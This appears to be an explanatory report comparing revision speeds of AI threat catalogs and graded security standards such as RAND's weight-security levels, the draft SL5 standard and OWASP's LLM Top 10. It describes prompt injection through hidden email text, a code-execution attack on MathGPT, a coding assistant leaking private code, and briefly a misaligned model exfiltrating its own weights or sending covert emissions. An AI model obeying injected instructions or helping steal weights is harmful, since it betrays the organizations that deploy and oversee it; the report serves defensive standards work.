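# How fast AI agent threat catalogs and graded security standards are revised, and whether application security belongs in weight-security levels

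## What threat catalogs and graded standards are, and why their speed matters

People who secure AI systems work from two main kinds of public document. A threat catalog lists types of attack or risk. A graded standard sets requirements in ascending levels, so that a developer, customer or regulator can state how much protection a system has. AI threat catalogs appear at intervals of a month to about a year, while formal graded standards have often gone many years between editions.

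The difference in speed matters because AI developers and standards writers now have to decide whether the security levels for protecting a model against theft should also cover attacks on the applications and agents that people build on top of it. RAND (2024), an American research organization, proposed five such levels, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of a standard for the highest. Both concentrate on preventing theft. Attacks on applications and agents are a related problem, but it is not obvious whether they belong in the same levels. One argument for keeping them out is that the threats change too quickly for a graded standard to follow.

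### Weights, agents and prompt injection

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are the product of the computing power, data and research that went into training. According to RAND, a thief who copies the weights needs only two more things to run the model without restrictions or monitoring. One is the model's architecture, meaning its structure before training, which the thief might infer from the weights. The other is enough computing power to run the model, at an estimated cost in 2024 of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

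An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions, such as running code, browsing or sending messages. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives a working definition of an agent as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. Some agent systems contain several sub-agents, and some run with little or no human oversight. An agent's security therefore depends on the code and permissions around the model as well as on the model.

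Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in text or other input so that an AI model reading it follows the attacker. The attacker may type the instructions directly or, as the cybersecurity outlet SC Media explains, plant them in outside material that the model has to process, often where no human would see them. Suppose a company's agent reads incoming email and can also open the company's files. An email arrives with a hidden line telling the reader to forward the latest contract to a certain address. An ordinary mail filter would not act on that line, but an agent might. The harm depends on what the agent can access.

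### Catalogs, controls and graded standards

"Excessive agency" is a typical entry in a threat catalog. It ranks third on the 2026 list of risks to language-model applications from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit foundation (OWASP, 2026). The entry covers AI systems that have more tools, permissions or independence than their tasks need. That is useful to a designer, but it sets no threshold for passing, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same agent's permissions are excessive. Other entries, such as "misinformation", are broader still. SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the full list.

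OWASP acknowledges this limit in its guidance on an older and better-known list, the Top 10 for web applications, which it calls "primarily an awareness document." It gives examples of entries that are hard to test. "Insecure design" is beyond the scope of most forms of testing, and an assessor has to interview staff and sample past incident responses to find out whether a company's logging and monitoring work. OWASP directs anyone who wants a testable standard to its Application Security Verification Standard.

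Organizations have nevertheless used the web list as a de facto standard since 2003, so the distinction between catalog and standard is less clear in contracts than in principle. This use has become harder to defend as the list's categories have widened. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review from a security testing firm, reports that half the categories now cover more than 30 types of software weakness each, and it advises against ordering a penetration test (a simulated attack) "according to the Top 10".

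A control is a specific safeguard that a standard requires and an assessor can check. NIST's *security control* glossary entry gives a similar definition, describing a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and meets a set of defined requirements. One example is dual authorization, from NIST SP 800-53, a general catalog of controls, rather than threats, for information systems. It requires two authorized people to approve certain privileged commands before the system executes them. An assessor can try such a command with one approval and see whether it runs.

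NIST leaves a blank in this control's text for each organization to fill in with the commands that matter to it. Thiergart and colleagues tell organizations to concentrate on operations that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys guarding them, and say that any operation on the weights needs at least one person with the highest staff clearance. Their draft is an overlay, a separate set of additions and changes to an existing catalog of controls, written for one kind of system. The NIST text itself stays the same.

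Graded standards arrange requirements like these in steps. FIPS 140-3 is the US federal standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys. NIST describes it as having "four increasing, qualitative levels of security". Other documents can then cite a level without repeating its requirements. The draft SL5 standard, for example, requires network encryptors validated to at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3. RAND's levels are also graded, from SL1 for amateur attackers to SL5 for the top operations of the most capable states, but RAND offers its lists of measures as guidance, not as a complete standard.

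### Three measures of speed

There are at least three ways to measure how fast a document changes, and the same document may be fast by one measure and slow by another.

- **Revision interval** is the time between two successive editions.
- **Turnover** is the share of a list's entries that are new, dropped or redefined from one edition to the next.
- **Adoption lag** is the time between publication of an edition and its use in audits, contracts or law.

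A catalog can have a very short revision interval and almost no turnover, for example if its publisher corrects one spelling mistake a month. Comparisons of turnover also need a common period. A standard that changes 80% of its requirements once every eight years changes far more per edition than a monthly catalog that changes 2% of its entries each time. But the standard changes only about 10% of its requirements per year, while the catalog changes about 24% of its entries if it changes different ones each month.

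Turnover is the hardest of the three to measure because an entry can keep its name while its meaning changes. In August 2026, prompt injection came first on OWASP's language-model list for the third time in a row, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported. Counting titles would show no change in that entry, but comparing definitions might show one each time, because SC Media describes OWASP's definition of prompt injection as "evolving".

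Adoption lag is only partly administrative. Auditors need time to learn a new text, and contracts that cite the old one may have years to run. Some requirements, such as secure facilities and specialized hardware, also take years to build, however quickly the standard is published. Thiergart and colleagues put these requirements in their first draft because nobody can retrofit them at short notice.

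### How old is the text in use?

If a new edition appears every T months and takes L months to be adopted, the edition in use is on average L + T/2 months old.

An edition is already L months old on the day it comes into use. It stays in use for T months, until its successor has gone through the same delay, so it is L + T months old when it is replaced. Its age rises steadily between these two values, so its average age is halfway between them, at L + T/2 months.

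The same calculation appears in communications engineering. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods for calculating how stale a receiver's latest update is, for instance when a car broadcasts its position to other cars. Its general formula adds the average product of the interval and the delay to half the average squared interval, then divides the sum by the average interval. When the interval T and the delay L are constant, this gives (T × L + T²/2) / T, or L + T/2.

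The table applies the estimate to a monthly catalog, a yearly list and a standard revised every eight years. The lags are illustrative.

| Revision interval | Average age, no adoption lag | Average age, 12-month lag | Average age, 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.5 months | 12.5 months | 24.5 months |
| 1 year | 6 months | 18 months | 30 months |
| 8 years | 48 months | 60 months | 72 months |

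With no lag, the text of the eight-year standard is on average 96 times as old as that of the monthly catalog. With a one-year lag for both, it is less than five times as old, so monthly publication loses most of its advantage if nobody uses the new text for a year. The eight-year standard still does badly in every column. With a one-year lag, its text is nine years old just before it is replaced, well above its average age.

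The estimate assumes evenly spaced editions and a constant lag, but real documents don't meet either condition exactly. Uneven spacing raises the average age, because a random moment is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one. For example, if a standard's revisions alternate between gaps of 2 years and 14 years, the average interval is still 8 years, but the general formula gives an average age of 6.25 years before any lag, compared with 4 years for even spacing.

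The estimate also assumes that users adopt every edition. An audit program that adopts only every twelfth release of a monthly catalog effectively has a yearly catalog. The lag may also depend on the interval between releases. Yates and colleagues explain that in communication networks, a source that sends updates as fast as it can may leave the receiver with older information, because the updates queue up on the way. Auditing differs from a data network, but if each release needs review before anyone may rely on it, more frequent releases could lengthen the lag.

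An old text does little damage if the threats it addresses have stayed the same, but if they have changed, even a text a few months old may miss something important. Judging the harm therefore requires turnover as well as the L + T/2 estimate, and preferably some evidence about the attacks themselves.

### The argument for keeping application security separate

The case for leaving application and agent security out of weight-security levels can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

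1. Threats to AI applications and agents change fast.
2. Graded standards change slowly.
3. Joining the two would make the application rules stale or the levels unstable.
4. Defenders can separate application threats from weight theft.

Therefore, application and agent security should stay outside weight-security levels.

People who work on agents often claim that threats change fast. OWASP's announcement of its 2026 list quotes Shankar Krishnan of the security firm PromptArmor, who says that agents are changing "at a pace that nobody can keep up with themselves" and that new kinds of component, such as connectors and plugins, bring new risks. Krishnan's firm works in this market, so his remark is weak evidence by itself. NIST treated the matter as open in January 2026, when it asked developers and researchers how threats to agents had changed over time and how they were likely to evolve.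 The revision histories of OWASP's lists for language-model applications and agents, and of MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, test this claim. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases. The claim holds only if these catalogs show high turnover in their entries as well as short intervals between revisions. Even then, a new entry may reflect a change in expert opinion more than a change in what attackers do.

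The claim that graded standards are revised slowly is easiest to check against FIPS 140 and IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems. FIPS 140-3 replaced an edition from May 2001. Two newer documents, AISVS and AIUC-1, are a harder test of the claim. Both set testable requirements for AI applications or agents, so their revision histories can show whether testable requirements are always revised slowly or only when certain institutions write them.

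Premise 3 poses a dilemma. If the joined standard keeps the slow schedule, its rules for agents will go out of date. If it keeps the fast one, the meaning of "SL3" could change every few months, along with the meaning of any contract or company policy that cites it. That would defeat much of the purpose of having levels, which RAND proposed partly because organizations that define their own requirements can reach "wildly different conceptions" of what good security takes. RAND also expects its lists of measures to need corrections over time. NIST's unfinished work on SP 800-53 controls for AI agents is a test of whether a slow catalog can use overlays to include fast-changing material. Another possible solution is an annex, a list or document that a standard refers to and that its publisher can revise without reissuing the standard.

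The fourth premise is about attacks, not publishing schedules. If it fails, separating application security from weight-security levels would leave theft routes that run through an agent ungraded, even if the separation made sense on other grounds. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes prompts that trigger the running of code but omits "prompt injection unrelated to code execution". Thiergart and colleagues already require developers to screen all outside data for adversarial content, including jailbreak attempts (inputs that try to make a model ignore its safety rules), partly because a successful attack could end in the theft of a protected model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets a precedent for separate levels by giving research know-how five of its own, but it does so because know-how is a different kind of asset, spread across documents, conversations and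 people's memories. Whether agents deserve the same treatment depends on how often an attack that starts with an agent can reach the weights, which in turn depends on how developers connect the two.

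## RAND's weight-security levels and the draft SL5 standard

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines the security levels to which application security might be added. The levels describe what it would take to stop increasingly capable thieves from copying a frontier model, meaning one at least as capable as any other of its time. Each level has a short definition, which specifies the attacker, and a longer benchmark, which lists the measures a system would need against that attacker. Definitions and benchmarks become outdated at different rates, so it matters which one a new rule would belong to.

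### How RAND built the levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies. With the experts' help, they sorted cyber operations into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and roughly estimated the people, time and money each requires. Each security level is the protection needed against operations in the category with the same number. The table uses the definitions from RAND's 2026 reprint.

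| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions, in standard operations | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
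| SL5 | The most capable institutions, in top-priority operations | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit the SL3 row badly because a disgruntled employee has far less money than a crime syndicate but much better access. RAND grouped the two because defending against either costs about the same.

The researchers next listed 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, in nine categories that range from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. They included a vector if they found evidence of real-world use, if several experts testified to secret uses, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each category of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), assuming that the victim was an average technology company with ordinary defenses.

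These scores largely determine the security level at which a measure is first required. A measure against an attack vector enters at the security level matching the lowest attacker category for which that vector scores above 1. For example, eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so a system needs protection against them only starting at SL4 or SL5. The researchers also adjusted the lists in discussion with experts, partly to build in redundancy, so the benchmarks can't be derived from the scores alone.

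Under this rule, a benchmark can go out of date while its level's definition stays the same. If a new tool lets a small criminal group carry out an attack that used to require an intelligence agency, the countermeasure should move from SL4 to SL3, although SL3 still means protection against crime syndicates and insiders. RAND warned that its scores described feasibility at the time and that some might change substantially.

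### What SL1, SL3 and SL5 aim to withstand

SL1 is meant to defend against hobbyists and more experienced hackers who attack targets at random. Its measures are ordinary good practice, such as multifactor authentication, commercial security products and best-effort encryption of the weights. An organization gets some of this protection just by using modern platforms and cloud providers. RAND considered SL1 inadequate against all but the most trivial attackers.

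At SL3 the defender must assume that the attacker already has an unexpected advantage, such as a job at the company or a software flaw that nobody else knows about. The benchmark is therefore designed to give an intruder as little as possible to attack. The organization stores the weights centrally and gives few people access to them. Even authorized users work through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive operations may need approval from more than one person. The benchmark also requires a program to detect insider threats and at least two independent layers of security, so that one failure does not expose the weights. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight.

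RAND defines SL1 to SL4 systems as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers. SL5 concerns a much stronger attacker, and its definition requires only a plausible claim that the system can thwart most operations. The SL5 benchmark puts the weights on a completely isolated network, under protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence, with an exception for models serving customers in production. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable and called for research into specialized hardware that could serve a model at that level of protection.

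The experts agreed about SL1 and SL2, and their differences over SL3 were mostly about details. They disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights and whether to limit the rate at which data leaves the systems that hold them. Fast-changing rules for agents might well disturb the levels, but the upper levels were already unsettled, which weakens one part of the case for keeping application security separate.

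### Theft is covered and misuse is not

*Securing AI Model Weights* covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND acknowledged that misuse through a model's legitimate interface and attacks on the model's integrity and availability are important, but left them out. A user who talks a deployed chatbot into giving dangerous advice therefore has not defeated any security level, and neither has an attacker whose hidden text makes a customer's agent forward a contract. A developer could fully meet the SL5 benchmark and its customers would still know little about whether their agents were safe.

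Deployment is still in scope as a place from which someone might steal the weights. One of the five environments the benchmarks consider is a public API, through which customers' programs send queries to a model. Two of the attack vectors require only normal access to the API: model extraction, in which the attacker works out the weights from a large number of answers, and distillation, in which the attacker uses the answers to train an imitation. Researchers had already used such access to recover the embedding matrices, which turn tokens into numbers, from several OpenAI models. The experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model this way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

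Another vector, prompt-triggered code execution, is a form of prompt injection. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that used the language model GPT-3 to turn users' questions into Python code and then ran the code. An attacker wrote a question that made GPT-3 produce code to read the application's environment variables, which often hold passwords and keys.

Because of vectors like these, the benchmarks already contain measures that an application security team would recognize. SL2 includes adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks so that it learns to resist them. SL3 adds detection of adversarial inputs and a limit on queries per set of credentials, and SL4 adds detection of adversarial outputs. The benchmarks include these measures because they protect the weights. An input filter may also prevent harmful answers, which is useful but does not count toward the level.

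These are also the measures most likely to become outdated. The researchers expected recommendations on AI-specific safeguards to "change rapidly over the coming years", and left out some techniques because there was little evidence that they worked. They had no similar concern about guards and locked doors, so some measures in a benchmark can go out of date much sooner than others.

RAND's report has changed little. An interim version came out in 2023 and the final report in 2024. A revision in June 2024 added acknowledgments, corrected formatting and made one addition to the appendix on attack vectors. In July 2026, RAND was still using the 2024 measures as the basis for its next set of levels.

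### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted a standard for the highest level, SL5. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025 and hosted by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). A small core team leads about 100 technical participants from AI developers, government and data-center companies. The aim is for developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists a roadmap and working prototypes of new security measures as further outputs.

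Version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard came out in March 2026 and appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, partly to make adoption easier, since high-security organizations already use that catalog. The draft covers 43 controls in ten families. A developer could not reach SL5 with these controls alone, because most of the ordinary controls for a high-security system come from elsewhere. Later versions are to build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud services that handle secret information.

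The 43 controls concentrate on work that has to start years ahead:

- **Buildings.** Any system with network access to protected information must be in a "Red Zone", built to the US government's standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with shielding against radio emissions and no wireless devices inside. Windows are forbidden unless a safety code requires them.
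- **Hardware.** AI chips must be able to prove their identity, keep their memory closed to the computer that hosts them and reject unsigned code. Buyers have to agree on these features with chip companies before a design goes to manufacture.
- **Staff.** Every position gets one of five sensitivity levels. People in the lowest are screened again every 18 months and people in the highest every 13 months. Only those with the highest clearance may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and never alone.

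Some of the documents behind the building rules are old, such as the 2010 directive on intelligence facilities and a 1992 memorandum on testing for electronic emissions. Eavesdropping equipment has improved since then, but a shielded wall still blocks radio signals, so age matters less here than it would for a list of prompt attacks.

### Isolated networks and weight enclaves

The draft places the SL5 Network inside the Red Zones, with no connections to outside networks. It contains "Weight Enclaves", smaller networks for the systems that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave must be in a single building and may not connect to other enclaves. Only vetted and signed code can run in an enclave. Programmers cannot write code interactively there, which rules out a common way of doing research.

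Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave. A thief who controlled the whole outgoing channel would need 8W/B seconds to remove W bytes at B bits per second. As an illustration, removing a two-terabyte model would take about 185 days at 1 megabit per second but less than two days at 100 megabits per second, so the limit has to be strict. The draft leaves the exact figure open. It assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs people legitimately need, and calls for other controls where they are not.

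This limit is durable because it slows down a spy, a piece of malware and the model itself in the same way, whether or not the attack is detected. But a filter for malicious prompts depends on some knowledge of what to look for.

The draft already covers agents. It expects protected models to write and run research experiments, and it allows this code to run without full human review in confined environments outside the enclaves. To save bandwidth, a protected model might send out only a high-level plan, which less capable models would carry out elsewhere on the SL5 Network. These rules govern what an agent may access and would apply regardless of which kinds of prompt injection were common at the time.

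The same design leaves out most of the agents that customers use. The SL5 Network contains no publicly accessible systems, so the draft does not cover agents that browse the web or answer customers' email. Rules for such agents would be more relevant to SL2, SL3 and SL4, whose benchmarks allow for models on the public internet.

### Screening for adversarial content

Attacks on applications enter the draft mainly through the data that a protected system takes in. External data may contain poisoned training examples, jailbreak attempts, or code written to fool an AI system that reviews code. The draft sets out a procedure for handling it:

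1. Incoming data goes to a staging area that is physically separate from internal systems.
2. Automated detectors screen it, whether it is text, code, images, audio or video.
3. Data that passes can move to internal systems, and suspicious data goes into quarantine.
4. People review the quarantined data, or a sample of it, before deciding whether to release it.

The organization keeps examples of the attacks it finds, to improve the detectors. It also records which version of a detector screened each piece of data, so it can rescreen the data when a much better version becomes available.

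The draft treats adversarial content as malicious code. NIST's control on malicious code already requires organizations to update their protection automatically as new releases come out, so the written requirement can stay the same for years while the detectors change every week. Antivirus software has long worked this way, and in principle it lets a slowly revised standard deal with a fast-changing threat.

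Nobody knows how to build a detector of adversarial content good enough for SL5. The draft calls robust detection "an open research problem" and says the best available defenses are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. It also leaves open how to test or certify a detector. An assessor could confirm that a company had a screening system and kept it up to date, but not that the system would stop a leading intelligence agency. Revising the standard more often would not solve this, because no adequate technique exists.

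A related threat is a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and might help to steal its own weights. The draft recognizes this threat but defers specific mitigations. Some of its controls would still help, including the limit on outgoing data and the shielding around the computer racks. The draft justifies the shielding partly by the possibility that an advanced model could send covert signals by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions.

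An undated web prototype, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, suggests how later rules could be added. It has a baseline version of SL5 and optional overlays for further assumptions, one of which is "AI as Insider Threat". The prototype is unsigned and two of its four options are placeholders, so it is weak evidence of what the task force will do. But its structure would let a developer adopt rules about misaligned models, or agents in general, without changing the baseline for everyone else.

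### Versions and updates

Developers of frontier AI need standards that are "updateable", according to the draft. A standard that covers concrete walls and chip designs can meet that need if its first version covers the items that take longest to put in place and later versions add the rest. The draft also puts the detailed rules for vetting staff in a separate framework document, which serves as an annex.

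The standard has too little revision history to show how quickly it will change. Thiergart and colleagues' web edition has an update dated June 4, 2026, but it is still numbered 0.1 and has no list of changes. Both it and the arXiv text have 43 controls in ten families, so the update probably did not change the overall scope, though it may have changed the wording of individual controls. The web edition also has a feedback form for each control, which could help the authors revise one requirement at a time.

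New rules for screening prompts would be far easier to adopt than new rules for buildings, because screening rules mostly affect software. Some controls in a standard might therefore take years to adopt and others weeks, so a single revision schedule would not suit either group especially well.

### A parallel scale for algorithmic insights

On July 20, 2026, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, which added a second scale instead of widening the first. The new scale covers the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Its five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five categories of attacker as the original levels, which the paper renames WSL1 to WSL5, for weight security levels.

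Unlike a set of weights, an insight may be only a few lines of code or an idea that a researcher mentions at a party. A two-kilobyte description of a training method would leave an enclave in about a sixtieth of a second at the illustrative limit of 1 megabit per second. Defenses that work well for weights are therefore much less useful for insights, so RAND relies on compartmentalization, dividing up knowledge so that few people or systems have all of it. ISL2 includes informal need-to-know sharing. By ISL5, nobody may work across the most sensitive compartments, and staff may have to live on site.

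Each insight level (ISL) includes the measures of the weight level (WSL) with the same number and adds others. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for WSL4 but only ISL2 because it thinks attackers are more interested in its weights. A company could not aim for ISL4 and only WSL2, because ISL4 includes the WSL4 measures. A separate scale for agents could build on the weight levels in the same way.

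The new report lists 44 attack vectors. RAND counts 38 as coming from the 2024 list and six as new: elicitation (drawing out secrets in conversation), former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, looking over someone's shoulder, and poisoned training data that makes a model leak insights. But comparing the two tables by title shows that 30 of the old entries reappear, eight are missing and 14 titles are new. The missing entries include model distillation and password guessing. The report does not mark eight of the 14 new titles as new. These include seduction and leaks through AI coding assistants, though some may be reworked versions of old entries.

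The share of new entries is 14% by one count and 32% by the other. Neither figure measures how quickly the weight-security levels are revised, because the lists cover different assets.

The second scale covers application threats even though it is separate from the first. An AI coding assistant that can read all of a company's code may reveal parts of it to employees who don't have permission to see them. In one demonstration that RAND cites, researchers used prompt injection to make GitHub's assistant leak private source code. ISL4 therefore bans coding assistants that run on outside servers. This application rule belongs in the scale because the application can leak the asset the scale protects. By the same reasoning, a rule about agents would belong in the weight levels wherever an agent could leak the weights.

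The second scale also took time to produce. The researchers held their main workshop, with 20 experts, in May 2025 and published 14 months later. They called the scale a starting point and expected to revisit its assessments as AI capabilities advance. A process this slow could not keep up with every new entry in a monthly catalog, but it might not need to if most new entries are variations on attacks the scale already covers.

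### What lasts and what dates

The attacker definitions have lasted well so far. In 2026 RAND reproduced the 2024 categories and budgets and found them usable for a different asset. The definitions don't refer to particular software or attack methods, so they contain little that could go out of date.

They are not completely fixed, however. The definition of SL1 refers to what one person with limited expertise can do in several days for $1,000, which increases as tools improve. RAND noted that ready-made hacking toolkits already let people with very little expertise search systems for known flaws. The definition of SL5 refers to expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and public knowledge also advances. The same definitions therefore describe more dangerous attackers over time, and a company that does not change its security may fall below its level.

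The benchmarks go out of date more visibly. Several entries refer to specific outside documents, such as a 2023 edition of a US government model for network security, and will be outdated when those documents change. SL4 requires confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it, only "when available", because the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. That qualification becomes harder to justify as the technology matures.

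This affects what a company promises when it cites a level. RAND designed the levels to fit voluntary policies such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which match security to a model's risks. A promise to withstand OC3 attackers stays current but is hard to audit, because no one can observe every attack that might have succeeded. Auditors can more easily check a promise to implement the 2024 benchmark for SL3, but that promise becomes less informative each year. Rules for agents could likewise specify either the attackers to withstand or the measures to implement, and threats that change quickly are a problem mainly for rules that specify measures.

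## OWASP's lists for language-model applications and agents

If threats to AI applications and agents change quickly, OWASP's lists should change quickly too. OWASP has published three editions of its Top 10 for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots and most agents. In 2025 it began a second series, which covers agents. Together, the two series have enough history to compare how often OWASP publishes with how much its lists change.

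### Publication dates

OWASP has not revised its LLM list every year, although the edition names suggest a yearly schedule. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* dates version 0.5 to May 2023 and version 1.1 to October 2023. OWASP (2024) dates the "2025" edition to November 17, 2024, and OWASP (2026) dates the "2026" edition to August 3, 2026. Some accounts differ by a day or two. The "2025" edition therefore came about 13 months after version 1.1, and the "2026" edition came more than 20 months after that.

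Between October 2023 and August 2026, someone who adopted each edition on its first day would have been using a text that was about nine months old on average, and more than 20 months old just before the latest edition. Any delay in adoption adds to these figures. OWASP's own website, for example, was at least three months behind. In November 2026, the site menu on the page for *Securing Agentic Applications V2* still listed the 2025 list as the newest, although its replacement had come out in August.

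### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Before 2026, OWASP ranked the risks entirely by practitioners' judgment. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began. In 2026, his team had enough records of real incidents to use them in the ranking.

The team collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, then built classifiers to sort the records by type of risk. The classifiers could sort 6,639 of them, or 86%, and the rest had too little detail. In the final ranking, votes counted for three-quarters and incidents for one-quarter. The project leaders wanted incident data to be able to change an entry's rank when it differed widely from the votes, but they did not want one noisy year of data to override hundreds of practitioners.

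Incident data, with a quarter of the weight, could do little to change an entry's rank. As a simplified example, suppose the team had taken a weighted average of ranks. An entry that came tenth in the vote and first by incidents would score 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 1 = 7.75, so even the top incident rank would improve its score by little more than two places. Misinformation roughly followed this pattern, finishing seventh after ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents.

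Prompt injection, by contrast, came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A weighted average of its ranks would be at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, which is worse than the average for an entry that came second or third on both measures. Sensitive Information Disclosure, the entry on which votes and incidents agreed best, may well have been such an entry, yet it finished second, behind prompt injection. OWASP therefore probably combined scores instead of ranks, and prompt injection probably led the vote by a wide margin.

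Votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while incident data covers failures that have become public. Many of the project's supporters also sell AI security products. The first 11 sponsors OWASP (2024) announced included Palo Alto Networks, Snyk and HiddenLayer. This is a good reason to check votes against other evidence, though it does not show that the vote was biased.

### Does good defense explain the low count of prompt injections?

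OWASP attributes the gap to the money and effort that security teams put into fighting prompt injection, so that "fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as Infosecurity Magazine quotes it. The project leaders call this a "defense effect".

OWASP's explanation that the count is low because defenders are busy is plausible but hard to refute, since a high count would also have shown that prompt injection was dangerous. Companies have worked hard for much longer to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet those leaks rank high in both the vote and the incident data, so effort alone evidently does not keep a risk's incident count low.

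Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers' techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. If he is right, any effect from defenses must come mostly from limits on what a fooled model can do. For example, if an agent obeys a hidden instruction to send files but lacks permission to send them, it causes no harm and nobody reports an incident.

An independent study, *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026), allows a partial test. It draws on 295 security advisories (public notices of flaws in software packages) that mentioned LLM-related components and were published on the code-hosting site GitHub between January 2025 and January 2026. The researchers removed advisories for packages unrelated to LLMs and drew a random sample of 100 from the remaining 260. Two researchers independently labeled each sampled advisory with one or more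 of OWASP's 2025 categories. Their agreement was substantial, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| OWASP 2025 category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
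| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |
| System Prompt Leakage | 0 |
| Misinformation | 0 |

Prompt injection came third here, but the second through fifth categories differ too little for their order to mean much in a sample of 100. If good defenses were keeping prompt injection out of public databases, it should have been rare in this one too.

Labeling may account for much of the difference. An attack often starts with an injected prompt and ends with another failure, such as the application running a command it should not have run. Of the 18 advisories labeled prompt injection, ten were also labeled Improper Output Handling and ten Excessive Agency. Seven had all three labels, so 13 had at least one of the other two. If the researchers had allowed only one label per advisory and chosen the final failure, prompt injection could have fallen from 18 advisories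 to five or fewer. OWASP's count may have dropped in this way if its classifiers put each incident in a single category.

The choice of databases also affects the rankings. Misinformation ranked near the top of OWASP's incident data but did not appear in the GitHub sample. A false answer from a chatbot is rarely a flaw in a software package, so it would be more likely to appear in a database of AI harms. The GitHub sample is biased too, because it consists of flaws in packages that other developers install, which helps explain why Supply Chain came first.

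The defense effect may still be real, but OWASP's figures do not establish it. A proper test would need data on both failed and successful attempts, from companies with strong and weak defenses. Until someone collects such data, a change in an entry's rank is weak evidence that attackers have changed their behavior.

### Turnover in the LLM list

The table follows each category through the three editions, using the mapping in Respan (2026), a guide from an AI testing company. The mapping's 2025 order matches the list that Shifat and colleagues reproduce, and its 2026 order matches the one SC Media published in partnership with OWASP.

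| Category (2026 name where one exists) | 2023 rank | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change from 2025 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 | Up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 | Down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 | Down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 | Up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 | Up 2 |
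| Hidden Context Exposure | – | 7 | 8 | Down 1 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 | Down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 | 5 | 10 | Down 5 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | – | – | – |
| Model Theft | 10 | – | – | – |

All ten categories from the 2025 list remain in the 2026 edition. Their ranks changed by 18 places in total, an average of 1.8 per category. Randomly shuffling a list of n entries moves each one by (n² − 1) / (3n) places on average, or 3.3 for a list of ten, so the 2026 edition moved categories a little more than half as far as a random shuffle would. OWASP also changed its ranking method that year, so it is impossible to tell from the ranks alone how much of the movement came from new evidence, new opinions or the new formula.

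The entries changed more than their titles suggest. OWASP renamed System Prompt Leakage to Hidden Context Exposure. The entry still covers the system prompt, which is the standing instructions a developer gives a model, but it now also covers other material that the application supplies and the user does not see, such as descriptions of the available tools.

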